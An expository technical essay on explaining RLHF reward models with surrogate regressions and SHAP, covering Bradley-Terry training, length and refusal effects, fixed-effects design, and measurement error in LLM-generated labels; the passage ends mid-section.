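# Explaining reward models with surrogate regression models and SHAP

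## Reward models and surrogate models

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the score. Developers of chat models train it on human judgements so that responses people prefer get higher scores, and then use the scores to train the chat model. The score comes with no explanation, so if one answer gets 3.1 and another 0.4, the developer can't tell whether the difference comes from accuracy, tone or just length.

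One way to explain a reward model's output is to describe responses by properties that a person can name, fit a regression model that predicts the output from those properties, and use a method called SHAP to divide each prediction among them. The regression model is a surrogate, a simpler model that researchers fit to another model's output and study in its place. This approach works only if findings about the surrogate are also true of the reward model.

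### Training on preference pairs

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, y⁺, which a person chose, and y⁻, which the person rejected. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) describes the reward model as essentially a language model with a linear head. It processes text as a chat model does, but its last layer outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next word.

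The rule that links choices to scores comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts the derivation from hidden strengths. Every item i has a strength pᵢ > 0, and a judge picks i over j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) lets the score rᵢ take any value, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by exp(rᵢ) then leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))), which is the sigmoid function σ, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, applied to the difference between the two scores. For a reward model r the formula reads:

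p(y⁺ preferred) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The difference in the brackets is the score gap. Training searches for network weights that make the recorded choices probable, which comes down to minimising the average over all pairs of the log loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

When the gap is zero, the formula gives a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. The loss curve flattens as the gap grows, so a pair that the network ranks wrongly changes the weights a good deal, while a pair with a gap of 4 hardly changes them.

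The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the loss, so a score of 3.1 means little without the score of another response to the same prompt. The loss also has no term for why a response was chosen. If the chosen response is longer in most pairs, the network can lower its loss by giving length some weight, whether people chose those responses for their length or for the information in them.

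The trained reward model is then used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chat model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because of this role, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) treats the reward model as an optimisation target and not as an accurate representation of human values. Any feature that raises the score becomes more common in the chat model's responses, including features that nobody meant to reward.

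### Length and refusal

Length is the best-known example. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model pad ordinary answers with redundant phrases, then tested which version was preferred by several reward models and by chat models acting as judges. The padded version won 60.1 percent of the time, although the padding added nothing useful. In the same test with list formatting, the formatted version won 89.5 percent of the time. The training data are a likely source of these preferences. In pairs where only one response had list-style formatting, annotators had picked the formatted one 65.5 percent of the time, and the log loss turns that kind of imbalance into a higher score for formatted responses.

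Refusal is a harder case because the right score depends on the request. A reward model should score a refusal highly when the user asks for help with a crime and poorly when the user asks for a soup recipe, and a developer wants to know whether the model has learned that distinction or a blanket rule. The evidence so far differs by training data. Revel and colleagues studied a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, and found that this training had put more weight on refusing. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on two other datasets. They estimated that pairs were easier for the models to rank correctly when people had chosen the response that complied, and much harder when people had chosen the refusal. A developer could not have predicted either result just from knowing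 that the model had learned from human preferences.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing scores shows which responses a reward model ranks higher, but not which features or behaviours drive the difference. Why not apply an explanation method directly to the reward model?

### Why attribution to the input falls short

SHAP can run directly on a reward model, without a surrogate. The drawback is that it then explains the score in terms of tokens, the words and pieces of words into which software cuts a text, because these are the model's inputs. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives a toy example in which the text "I like apples" has a score of 2.1. Masking the tokens in every combination and scoring each masked version makes it possible to calculate how much "I", "like" and "apples" each contribute. The contributions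 add up to approximately the full score.

That is a sensible answer to the question of which words mattered, but it cannot give credit to politeness, because politeness is not one of the inputs. A response may be polite because of a "please", a softened verb, the order of its clauses, or, often, what it leaves out, and SHAP cannot assign credit to words that are absent. Length is even harder to credit, since every token adds to it and no single token represents it. Adding up the credit of all the words in a polite phrase does not help either, because the total covers all the effects of those words, including the effect of their meaning. The developer wants to know how the score would differ between responses that are polite and responses that are not, which requires politeness to be a variable.

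One could build the variable into the reward model. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) does this by training a reward model on HH-RLHF with structured features alongside the text. SHAP can then credit those features as real inputs. However, the explanation applies only to this new model, not to the text-only reward model already in use. Since the new model still receives the full text, some of its sensitivity to a property may also come from the text and not be credited to the corresponding feature.

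A surrogate leaves the reward model unchanged. The researcher measures politeness, length, refusal and any other features that seem relevant in each response, then fits a second model with these measurements as its only inputs. Each attribution on the second model is therefore to a named feature, but the surrogate can attribute reward only to features the researcher chose to measure. He et al. make the same criticism of other methods that use a fixed list of attributes, since the list may be too coarse and may leave out some preferences.

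### Where surrogates come from

The idea of a surrogate model is about thirty years old. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* fitted decision trees to the outputs of neural networks instead of to the true classes. The networks classified such things as heart-disease patients and stretches of DNA. The paper measured both each tree's accuracy, which is how often it matched the true classes, and its fidelity, which is how often it matched the network. Later work calls such a model a global surrogate if it is meant to approximate the original over the whole range of inputs, and a local surrogate if it is meant to do so only near a single case.

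Craven and Shavlik's trees used the same inputs as the networks, and those inputs were already readable (the voting data, for instance, recorded how members of Congress had voted). A surrogate for a reward model takes measurements of the text instead of the text itself, so some information is lost. For example, two responses can be equally long, equally polite and free of refusals even though one is right and the other wrong.

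Craven and Shavlik could also generate new cases, have the network classify them, and so gather data wherever the tree needed it. This is harder when the surrogate's inputs are named features. The surrogate can take "two hundred words, polite, no refusal" as an input, but the reward model can only score an actual text. Someone has to write a response that fits the description, and that response will have many other properties too.

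### The procedure from scores to a claim

Suppose a researcher has a trained reward model and tens of thousands of preference pairs. The researcher first runs the model on every response and records the scores. The next important choice is whether the regression should predict a single score, the score gap between two responses, or a less direct measure, such as how reliably the model ranks the pair. The score gap is the simplest example.

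To get features for the regression, Revel and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo label each text as having or lacking each of 19 features, including harmlessness, eloquence and refusal. Verhoeven and colleagues annotated 84 features per response using word counts, small classifiers and a language model. If the regression predicts the gap in reward between two responses, its features must also be differences, such as the length of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

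The researcher then fits the surrogate. Revel and colleagues used a linear regression, which gives each feature one coefficient, so they could read their results directly from the model. Verhoeven and colleagues used a small three-layer neural network, which can capture nonlinear effects and interactions between features. It has no single coefficient per feature, so they needed SHAP.

The researcher checks the surrogate's fit on pairs not used to fit it before interpreting the results. The usual measure is R², the share of the variance in the predicted quantity that the surrogate accounts for. If R² is near zero, the surrogate's attributions cannot be used to explain the reward model, even if they look clear.

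SHAP then explains each of the surrogate's predictions separately. It takes the difference between the prediction for a pair and the average prediction, and divides it among the features using a rule from game theory. It also needs a background sample, a set of data from which it draws values for features it treats as unknown.

Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response in a pair 1.8 points above the rejected one. The surrogate predicts a gap of 1.5 for this pair, compared with its average prediction of 0.3 over all pairs. SHAP might split the difference of 1.2 into +0.8 for length, +0.5 because only the rejected response was a refusal, and −0.1 for politeness. These values and the average add up to the surrogate's prediction of 1.5. The reward model's actual gap is 0.3 points larger, and SHAP does not attribute that remainder to any feature.

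Researchers then have to summarise thousands of SHAP explanations of individual predictions. The most common summary is the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of a feature's contribution regardless of its sign. Other measures also show the direction of the contribution. Researchers may then conclude that "the reward model favours long responses" without mentioning the surrogate, even though all the SHAP values were calculated from it. Verhoeven and colleagues explicitly interpret their SHAP values "assuming the regression models are reasonable proxies for the RMs themselves".

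### Human preference, reward model, surrogate

A claim like "people prefer longer answers" may rest on evidence about what people choose, what the reward model scores highly, or what the surrogate has learned. These differ in practice.

A reward model often disagrees with the human labels it was trained on, so explaining the labels would be a poor way to explain the model. In HH-RLHF, Revel and colleagues found that the trained reward model gave the higher score to the rejected response in 26 percent of pairs. Not all of these disagreements are errors by the model, and some of the human labels are probably noise. Where the reward model disagreed with the human choice both before and after training on the dataset, GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choice in only 34 percent of pairs, compared with 86 percent where the reward model agreed with it both times. Many of the paired responses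 were also nearly indistinguishable.

Human choices and reward model rankings can even correlate with the same features in opposite directions. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness). The features' average correlation with human choices was −0.12, a slight dislike, while their average correlation with a strong reward model's rankings of the same pairs was +0.36. A regression fitted to the human choices would, on average, get the sign wrong if used to explain the reward model, so the surrogate has to be fitted to the reward model's output rather than the preference labels.

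The results of a surrogate regression can reflect the reward model and not just the texts. Revel and colleagues ran the same regression twice on the same texts with the same feature labels. The first run used scores from a reward model that had not yet been trained on HH-RLHF, and the second used scores from its successor, which had. The coefficient for harmlessness went from −0.85 to 2.09. Only the scores differed, so the change must come from the reward models.

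The regression coefficient of 2.09 means that texts GPT-4 Turbo labelled harmless scored about two points higher than texts it labelled harmful, with the other measured features held constant. It could be inaccurate if the labels are unreliable, or if harmless texts tend to share some unmeasured property that the reward model scores highly.

A surrogate can predict human choices well without describing the reward model well. Craven and Shavlik extracted a tree to explain a network that recognised promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The tree matched the true classes in 87.6 percent of test cases but matched the network's predictions in only 85.7 percent.

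## Which output of the reward model the regression predicts

Fitting the surrogate to the reward model still leaves a choice of output. Take a prompt with two responses that score 3.1 and 0.4, and suppose that the person who compared them chose the second. A regression could have any of these targets:

| Target | Value in the example | What the regression explains |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3.1 for one response, 0.4 for the other | The score of a single text, including whatever all responses to the prompt have in common |
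| Score gap | 2.7 | How far the reward model puts one response ahead of the other |
| Preference probability | 0.94 | The same lead, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 |
| Agreement with the human label | No | Where the reward model and the person differ |
| Human label | Second response | What the person chose |

A regression on the human label describes the annotators, not the reward model. Whether the model agrees with the human label depends on both the model and the annotator. The raw score, the gap and the probability come from the reward model alone, but they are not interchangeable.

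### Raw scores across prompts

Since the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score gaps, it leaves the general level of a prompt's scores open, and that level can differ from prompt to prompt. Let c(x) be any function of the prompt, and define a second reward model r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then:

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + c(x) − r(x, y⁻) − c(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

No amount of preference data can distinguish between r(x, y) and r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), even if c(x) is +5 for a question about soup and −40 for a question about tax. A trained network does have a definite reward level for each prompt, but the human comparisons did not determine that level. If an answer about soup scores 3.1 and an answer about tax scores 1.2, those scores do not show which answer is better.

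This can give a coefficient the wrong sign in a regression on raw scores. Suppose there are two prompts, one harmful and one harmless, with two responses each. On the harmful prompt, a refusal scores −3 and a compliant response scores −4, so the reward model favours refusing by 1 point. On the harmless prompt, both responses comply and both score 0. A regression of the raw scores on refusal compares −3 with the average of the other three scores, −1.33, and gives refusal a coefficient of −1.67. The sign is wrong because the only refusal is on the harmful prompt, where scores are lower overall.

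### One intercept per prompt

The remedy is to compare each response only with other responses to the same prompt. Statisticians do this with fixed effects, which means giving every prompt its own intercept. For prompt i and response j, the regression is:

rᵢⱼ = αᵢ + β·fᵢⱼ + error

Here fᵢⱼ is the list of the response's features, β is the list of coefficients, and β·fᵢⱼ is the sum of each coefficient times its feature. The intercept αᵢ absorbs the prompt's constant, whatever its value.

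With two responses per prompt, a researcher can get the same coefficients without estimating any intercepts. Least squares looks for the αᵢ and β that make the sum of squared errors smallest. Fix β for the moment, and write e₁ and e₂ for what remains of the two scores after subtracting β·fᵢ₁ and β·fᵢ₂. The best αᵢ is then the average of e₁ and e₂. Subtracting it leaves errors of (e₁ − e₂)/2 and −(e₁ − e₂)/2, whose squares add up to (e₁ − e₂)²/2. But e₁ − e₂ is just the score gap minus β times the feature differences. Summed over all prompts, the quantity to minimise is therefore:

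½ Σ (Δrᵢ − β·Δfᵢ)²

This is the least-squares problem for a regression of score gaps on feature differences with no intercept, so both regressions give the same β. In the example with two prompts, the responses to the harmless prompt don't differ in refusal, so that prompt doesn't affect the coefficient on refusal. The harmful prompt gives the correct value, +1. With k responses to a prompt, the equivalence still holds if the regression on gaps uses all pairs of responses and weights each pair by 1/k.

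Leaving out the intercept makes the order of the two responses irrelevant, because reversing a pair changes the sign of both Δr and Δf and leaves the squared error unchanged. An intercept would make the fit depend on that order. If the researcher always subtracts the rejected response's values from the chosen one's, the intercept becomes the average difference in reward between the chosen and rejected responses when their measured features are equal. The regression then depends on human labels, although it was supposed to describe only the reward model.

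One drawback of differencing is that it removes any feature with the same value for both responses, including every property of the prompt, such as its topic. To test whether the model rewards refusals only on harmful requests, a researcher can still multiply the difference in refusal by an indicator for a harmful request.

### Swapping the responses

Swapping the two responses flips the sign of the gap between their rewards, so a gap of 2.7 becomes −2.7. A surrogate g that predicts this gap from feature differences d should therefore satisfy g(−d) = −g(d), as a linear regression without an intercept always does.

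A product of two feature differences does not. Suppose a researcher adds the product of the length difference and the politeness difference, hoping to find out whether the two features reinforce each other. If the first response is one unit longer and one unit more polite, the product is 1. After a swap both differences are −1, and the product is still 1. With a coefficient of 0.5, the term adds half a point in favour of whichever response happens to come first in the data. (The product of a difference and a property of the prompt is harmless, because only one of its factors changes sign.)

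What should an interaction look like? If the score of a single response contains a term a·b, the gap contains a₁b₁ − a₂b₂. Some algebra turns this into:

a₁b₁ − a₂b₂ = b̄·Δa + ā·Δb

The bars stand for averages over the two responses. The right-hand side contains levels as well as differences, so a surrogate that receives only differences cannot represent the interaction exactly. Nonlinear effects cause the same problem. If the reward for length levels off, a step from 100 to 200 words is worth more than a step from 1,100 to 1,200, but the difference is 100 words in both cases. A researcher can avoid the problem by computing products and nonlinear terms for each response before subtracting. More generally, one can fit a function h to the features of single responses and predict the gap as h(f₁) − h(f₂), which by construction changes sign when the responses are swapped.

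A neural network trained on feature differences may not reverse the sign of its prediction when the two responses are swapped, particularly if the data list every pair as chosen minus rejected. Including each pair in both orders during training helps. Replacing the network's output g(d) for a feature difference d with ½(g(d) − g(−d)) after training enforces the sign reversal exactly.

### What the sigmoid does to additivity

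The preference probability is the sigmoid of the gap, so both rank pairs in the same order. However, the effect of one extra point on the probability depends on the size of the gap. It raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 when the gap is 0, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 when the gap is 3.

Suppose a reward model adds 3 points for a long response and 1 point for a polite one, with no interaction between them. Politeness then adds 1 point to the reward gap in every pair where only one response is polite. It raises the probability that the polite response is preferred by 0.23 when the responses are equally long, but by only 0.03 when the polite one is also the long one. A surrogate that predicts the probability therefore needs an interaction between length and politeness, even though the reward model has none. Attributions on that surrogate make politeness look less important in pairs where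 length already makes one response very likely to be preferred.

The target also affects which pairs dominate the fit. Predicting a gap of 6 when the true gap is 8 adds as much squared error as predicting −1 when the true gap is 1. In probabilities, the first error is 0.9975 instead of 0.9997, and the second is 0.27 instead of 0.73. A surrogate fitted to gaps therefore has to predict the size of large gaps accurately, while one fitted to probabilities gets most of its error from close pairs. Gaps suit a developer who wants to know what reinforcement learning will encourage, since that procedure uses the scores themselves. Probabilities more closely reflect which response wins.

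Average reward gaps can't be recovered from probabilities that have been averaged over several models. Verhoeven and colleagues used two such averages as regression targets. One was the probability of the human choice averaged over several trained reward models, and the other was the average difference in that probability between models that had and had not trained on the pair. Suppose two models give a pair gaps of 0 and 4. Their average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to a gap of about 1, but their average gap is 2.

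### A linear surrogate for scores on HH-RLHF

Revel and colleagues ran a linear regression with fixed effects on HH-RLHF. It predicts the raw score and gives each of the 160,800 pairs its own intercept. The two reward models came from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, and each had 435 million parameters. The earlier one was trained on web answers, summaries and synthetic instructions, and the later one on the same data plus HH-RLHF. The work dates from 2024 and the reward models were small even then, so the numbers should not be applied to current models.

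Before fitting, they removed features that the other features nearly determine. They dropped any feature with a variance inflation factor above 5. This factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² comes from regressing one feature on all the others, so a value above 5 means the others explain more than 80 percent of that feature's variance. The paper does not name the dropped features. Its coefficients do not include the whole-conversation labels for coherence and human-like self-description, which overlap with labels for the last response alone. Dropping a near-duplicate makes the remaining feature's coefficient more stable, but that coefficient then reflects the contributions of both features.

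Revel and colleagues obtained these coefficients, among others, in points of reward:

| Label of the text | Before training on HH-RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment (one step more positive) | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Good vocabulary in the human's own turns | 0.26 | 0.21 |

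A coefficient of −0.85 means that, between two responses that differ only in the harmlessness label, the earlier model prefers the harmless one with probability 0.30. The later model prefers it with probability 0.89. A change in the overall scale of the scores cannot explain the table, because the weight on eloquence fell while the weight on helpfulness rose.

With fixed effects, each label's coefficient is estimated only from pairs in which the two responses differ on that label. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 94.2 percent of chosen responses and 89.5 percent of rejected ones as harmless, so the harmlessness label can differ in at most 16 percent of pairs. The harmlessness coefficient of 2.09 is still based on thousands of pairs. The negative coefficient for coherence is harder to interpret, because it is based on comparing texts with the same labels for helpfulness, honesty and eloquence, and a text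 that is helpful and eloquent but incoherent is unusual.

The last row of the table, a label for the human's vocabulary, should not have a coefficient. Both texts in a pair share the prompt, so the label should be the same for both and cancel out. The coefficient presumably comes from pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo labeled the same words differently depending on the response that followed. The standard errors in the table are still small (0.02 for this label) because they measure only how precisely the data determine each coefficient.

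A second regression in the paper predicts the "reward shift". This treats a pair's two scores as a point in the plane and measures the angle, seen from the origin, between the point before training on HH-RLHF and the point after. The objection about prompt constants applies to this target. If the scores go from (1, 0) to (2, 0), the angle is zero. Adding 1 to both of the later scores gives (3, 1) and an angle of 18 degrees, although the later model's preference between the two responses is the same. The constant doesn't affect the coefficients in the regression that predicts the score itself, because the intercepts absorb it.

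### Agreement with the human choice

The earlier OpenAssistant model agreed with the human choice in 57 percent of pairs. The later model disagreed with the human choice in 26 percent of pairs, including 18 percent where both models disagreed with it and 8 percent where only the later model did. Revel and colleagues regressed this disagreement on the features, with separate coefficients for the chosen and the rejected response.

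Most features have coefficients of similar size and opposite sign for the chosen and rejected responses. A refusal has a coefficient of −0.11 as the chosen response, meaning disagreement is less likely, and +0.13 as the rejected response. The coefficients for eloquence are −0.08 and +0.12. This pattern is expected because the regression on scores had already found that the reward model scores refusals and eloquence highly. The model ranks a pair "wrongly" when people rejected the response with the features it rewards. The regression on agreement is useful for finding pairs where the model and the annotators disagree, but it cannot show which of them is wrong.

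The size of these effects is also somewhat uncertain. The paper describes the regression as logistic, so a coefficient of 0.13 would mean about 14 percent higher odds of disagreement. But refusals make up only 4.8 percent of chosen responses, and with 160,800 pairs a standard logistic regression cannot give such a feature a standard error below about 0.023. The published standard error is 0.0055, roughly what an ordinary linear regression on a target of 0 and 1 would produce. In a linear regression, 0.13 would mean 13 percentage points more disagreement, a much larger effect.

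Revel and colleagues then had Mistral 7B, a small open language model, rewrite a random 1 percent of the pairs, with instructions to change only vocabulary and grammar and keep the meaning, intent and intensity of every sentence. A text-similarity model scored the rewrites as close to the originals. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the rewrites for helpfulness, harmlessness, coherence, eloquence and sentiment, and the researchers analysed only texts whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed.

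Agreement with the human choice fell from 74 to 71 percent. The researchers tested which label changes were associated with a switch from agreement to disagreement. Of twelve coefficients for coherence, eloquence and sentiment, only two were significant. A switch was more likely when the chosen response became less positive (coefficient 0.12) and when the rejected response became more positive (0.10). The researchers interpret each as making the odds of a switch about 1.1 times as high, although the standard errors raise the same doubt as before.

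This is better evidence than a regression on the original texts, because each text can be compared with its own earlier version. It is still not a controlled test of sentiment, because Mistral received no instruction to make the texts more or less positive. Sentiment changed incidentally, perhaps along with other things. In the regression on scores, eloquence raises the predicted score by 0.81 points, but gaining or losing it in a rewrite had no detectable effect on agreement. This may be because a change in score affects agreement only if it reverses the order of the pair.

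Unstable labels are another possible reason. Revel and colleagues also had two other language models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, label 1 percent of the dataset. These models largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on harmlessness and coherence, and somewhat less on helpfulness. On sentiment and eloquence, their labels were in some cases entirely uncorrelated with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the researchers caution that the labels they used may not generalize. The finding about harmlessness is therefore better supported than the finding about eloquence or the rewriting result for sentiment.

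### Regressing the choices themselves

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, used choices as the target instead of scores. They took 5,240 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users talk to two models at once and pick the better response. Besides the users' choices, they collected choices on the same pairs from 32 language models. GPT-4 Turbo rated the responses on properties such as friendliness, clarity and the number of severe errors, 29 in all. Each property entered the regression as φᵢ = +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether response A did better than, as well as, or worse than response B. For length, they counted words and recorded a difference only if the shorter response had fewer than 70 percent of the words of the longer one. The regression was:

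P(A preferred) = σ( Σ αᵢφᵢ )

The regression has no intercept, so swapping the two responses changes a probability p to 1 − p, which is the equivalent of sign symmetry for probabilities. Language models tend to favour a response for being first or for being second, so Li and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the language models' choices. A reward model doesn't need this correction because it scores each response separately.

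The weights differed considerably between judges. When two responses were otherwise equal, people had a 63 percent probability, averaged over types of request, of preferring the one with fewer severe errors. For GPT-4 Turbo, the probability was 76 percent. People were indifferent to minor errors, disliked responses that admitted the model's limits, and liked responses that supported their own opinions. The regressions reproduced 78 percent of the human choices and 87 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's, though Li and colleagues do not specify whether these figures come from pairs held out of the fitting. They note that their model assumes every property acts independently, so it may miss interactions.

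The 63 percent figure holds only for pairs that are equal in every other respect, where the sigmoid is steepest. If other properties already give one response a 90 percent chance, having fewer severe errors would raise that chance only to about 94 percent. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) also fits a logistic regression to choices, but converts each coefficient into a predicted difference in win rate between positive and negative values of the feature. For directly fulfilling a sensitive request instead of refusing, that difference was about four percentage points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for human judges.

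Li and colleagues also tested whether their weights could predict how a judge would evaluate new responses. The weights did so only partly. They instructed GPT-4 Turbo to write responses with the three properties that had the highest weights for a given judge, or the three with the lowest, and entered them in AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares responses with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary ones. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the highest-weighted properties raised the win rate from 50 to 82 percent, but the lowest-weighted ones did not lower it. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the highest-weighted properties raised the win rate by less than a percentage point, but the lowest-weighted ones cut it to 22 percent.

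A researcher could apply the same regression to a reward model by replacing the human choice with whichever response the model scores higher. The weights would then describe the reward model rather than the annotators, but the regression would treat a score gap of 0.1 the same as a gap of 5.

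## How responses are turned into features

A surrogate uses only measured properties, so errors in the measurements become errors in the explanation. Some properties, such as word count, are easy to measure exactly. Others, such as sycophancy, require judgement, and with tens of thousands of pairs, researchers have to leave that judgement to software.

### Counts, classifiers, labels and metadata

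The simplest features are counts. Verhoeven and colleagues used spaCy, a standard library for splitting text into words and sentences, to count the sentences, distinct words and named entities in each response, and to calculate averages such as syllables per word. The word and sentence counts contain almost no error, but the named entity counts are less reliable because spaCy finds entities with a statistical model that makes mistakes. Even when calculated exactly, the type-to-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) is an imperfect measure of how varied the vocabulary is. It also falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat, and rises if the text is gibberish. The reward models ranked pairs more reliably when the chosen response had the lower ratio, and Verhoeven and colleagues suspect this is because a few rejected responses were full of long, random tokens.

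Trained classifiers can measure properties that counts cannot capture. The same study used them for 23 dialogue acts (such as apologising or giving an opinion), 28 emotions and four levels of politeness. Its features were the logits, the raw numbers a classifier computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. The researchers expected the classifiers to be less accurate on chat responses than on their own training data. They argue that this does little harm, since the logit for anger only has to rise when there are signs of anger. But the logit must also not rise for other reasons, such as short, blunt sentences, or its coefficient will reflect those as well as anger. The dialogue-act classifier also read only the first sentence of each response, so it could not distinguish a response that apologises and then answers in full from one that apologises and stops.

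For properties that depend on the meaning of the whole response, researchers ask a language model yes/no questions. Verhoeven and colleagues had gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, label 16 behaviours, including compliance, refusal and disclaimers, and three kinds of sycophancy. They are "reasonably confident" in the labels because they took the prompts from earlier papers on language model responses, but this doesn't show how often the labels are wrong. *The Use of LLMs to Annotate Data in Management Research* tested this kind of labelling on sustainability claims in crowdfunding projects, and found that changes to the prompt could significantly affect the later analysis. Labels can also vary with things that should be irrelevant, as GPT-4 Turbo's labels for the human's own words did in the HH-RLHF study.

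Many datasets also record who wrote the prompt and which chat model wrote the response. Such metadata are usually accurate, but the reward model never receives them, so any effect has to come through the text. The recorded property may also be a proxy for something else. For example, Community Alignment, one of Verhoeven and colleagues' two datasets, records users' education. Users with at most secondary education stood out in the regression, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so the regression could hardly separate education from other differences between the waves.

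### From single responses to pairs

A surrogate that predicts the score gap between two responses needs one value per feature for each pair. For counts and logits, this is the first response's value minus the second's. A yes/no label becomes 1 if only the first response has the property, −1 if only the second has it, and 0 otherwise.

The value 0 covers pairs where both responses refuse and pairs where neither does. It also hides differences of degree, for example when one response apologises in half a sentence and the other for a whole paragraph. A researcher can instead ask the language model which of the two responses shows the property more. This captures those differences, but the answer may depend on which response comes first. It also gives no value for a single response, so the researcher cannot fit a function h to single responses and predict the gap as h(f₁) − h(f₂).

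Facts about the user or the conversation are the same for both responses, so they would cancel out if one response's features were subtracted from the other's. Verhoeven and colleagues kept them as 0/1 variables for the whole pair. This suits their target, how reliably the reward models reproduce the human choice, because some users' choices may be harder to predict than others'. If the target were the gap between the two responses' scores, such a variable could only shift the prediction towards whichever response comes first.

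Rescaling can cause a similar problem. Researchers often subtract the mean from each feature and divide by its standard deviation. If each feature is the chosen response's value minus the rejected response's, and chosen responses are 20 words longer on average, subtracting the mean gives two equally long responses a length difference of −20 words. It is safer to divide by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean, or to first randomize the order of the responses within each pair, which brings the mean close to zero.

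### What measurement error does to a coefficient

Let f be the true value of a feature, with variance σ². The researcher records w = f + u, where the error u has variance σ_u² and is unrelated to f and to the score. If the score r rises by β for every unit of f, a regression of r on w has the slope:

cov(w, r) / var(w) = β·σ² / (σ² + σ_u²) = β·λ

The errors spread out the recorded values without changing the scores, so the fitted line is flatter than the true one. With σ² = 1 and σ_u² = 0.25, λ is 0.80, and a feature worth 2 points appears to be worth 1.6.

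Comparing two responses to the same prompt makes this worse, because such responses tend to be alike. Suppose their true values correlate at 0.8. The difference between the true values then has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.8) × σ² = 0.4, while the two independent errors add up to a variance of 0.5. This gives λ = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5) = 0.44, and the 2 points now look like 0.89. Giving each prompt its own intercept doesn't help, since it produces the same coefficients. Comparisons within prompts therefore require much more accurate labels than comparisons across prompts.

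Errors that both responses share cancel in the difference, as when the language model misunderstands a prompt and mislabels both responses in the same way. In the example, λ would return to 0.80 if the errors also correlated at 0.8.

With yes/no labels, the error depends on the true label, because a true yes can only be mislabelled as a no. For single responses, λ is replaced by the share of true cases among responses labelled yes minus the share among responses labelled no. Suppose 5 percent of responses are refusals, and the labelling model catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the other responses. The model is right about 95 percent of the time, but only 49 percent of the responses it flags are refusals, compared with 0.6 percent of those it doesn't flag, so the slope shrinks to 0.48 of its true value.

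In a regression with several features, the credit that a noisy feature loses goes partly to features that correlate with it. Suppose a reward model responds only to how completely a response answers the question, and ignores length. The differences in completeness and length are measured in standard deviations and correlate at 0.6, and the reward rises by 1 point per standard deviation of completeness. The researcher counts length exactly but has a completeness label with λ = 0.44. Least squares then gives completeness a coefficient of 0.34 and length 0.40.

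Length gets more credit than the noisy label because it contains information about completeness that the label lacks. Including length raises R² from 0.44 to 0.58, so checking the surrogate's fidelity would not expose the mistake. This matters for any study that combines exact counts with labels from a language model, as Verhoeven and colleagues' does. If length gets more credit than compliance, that may be partly because length is easier to measure.

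### When the labels share the reward model's biases

Random errors in a feature's labels shrink its coefficient when it is the only feature in the regression, but errors that correlate with the score can give a nonzero coefficient to a feature the reward model ignores. Suppose a reward model favours long responses and ignores helpfulness, and the language model that labels helpfulness tends to call long responses helpful. The helpfulness label then correlates with the score and gets a positive coefficient, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the reward model rewards helpfulness.

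Adding length to the regression would help in this case. But the two models may also share a bias towards something nobody measured, such as a confident tone, which therefore can't be added. Shared biases are likely because a reward model is usually a fine-tuned language model, and developers train both kinds of model on human preferences. The preferences for padding and lists in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests may be examples.

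Agreement between several labelling models is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right. Narrow questions, such as "does the response contain a bulleted list?", leave less room for bias than broad ones, such as "is the response eloquent?". The most direct check is to have people label some of the responses and test whether the language model's errors correlate with the reward model's scores.

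### Corrections from a hand-labelled sample

Such a sample can also correct the regression. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), Egami and colleagues propose design-based supervised learning for this purpose. The title's "surrogates" are cheap labels that stand in for expert ones, not surrogate models. They warn that using these labels directly can bias the estimates and invalidate the confidence intervals, even when the labels are highly accurate.

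The method starts with a random sample of documents for experts to label, where the researcher knows each document's probability π of entering the sample. Write Ŷ for the machine's label, Y for the expert's, and R = 1 for documents in the sample and 0 for the rest. The regression then uses this corrected value in place of the label:

Ỹ = Ŷ + (R/π)·(Y − Ŷ)

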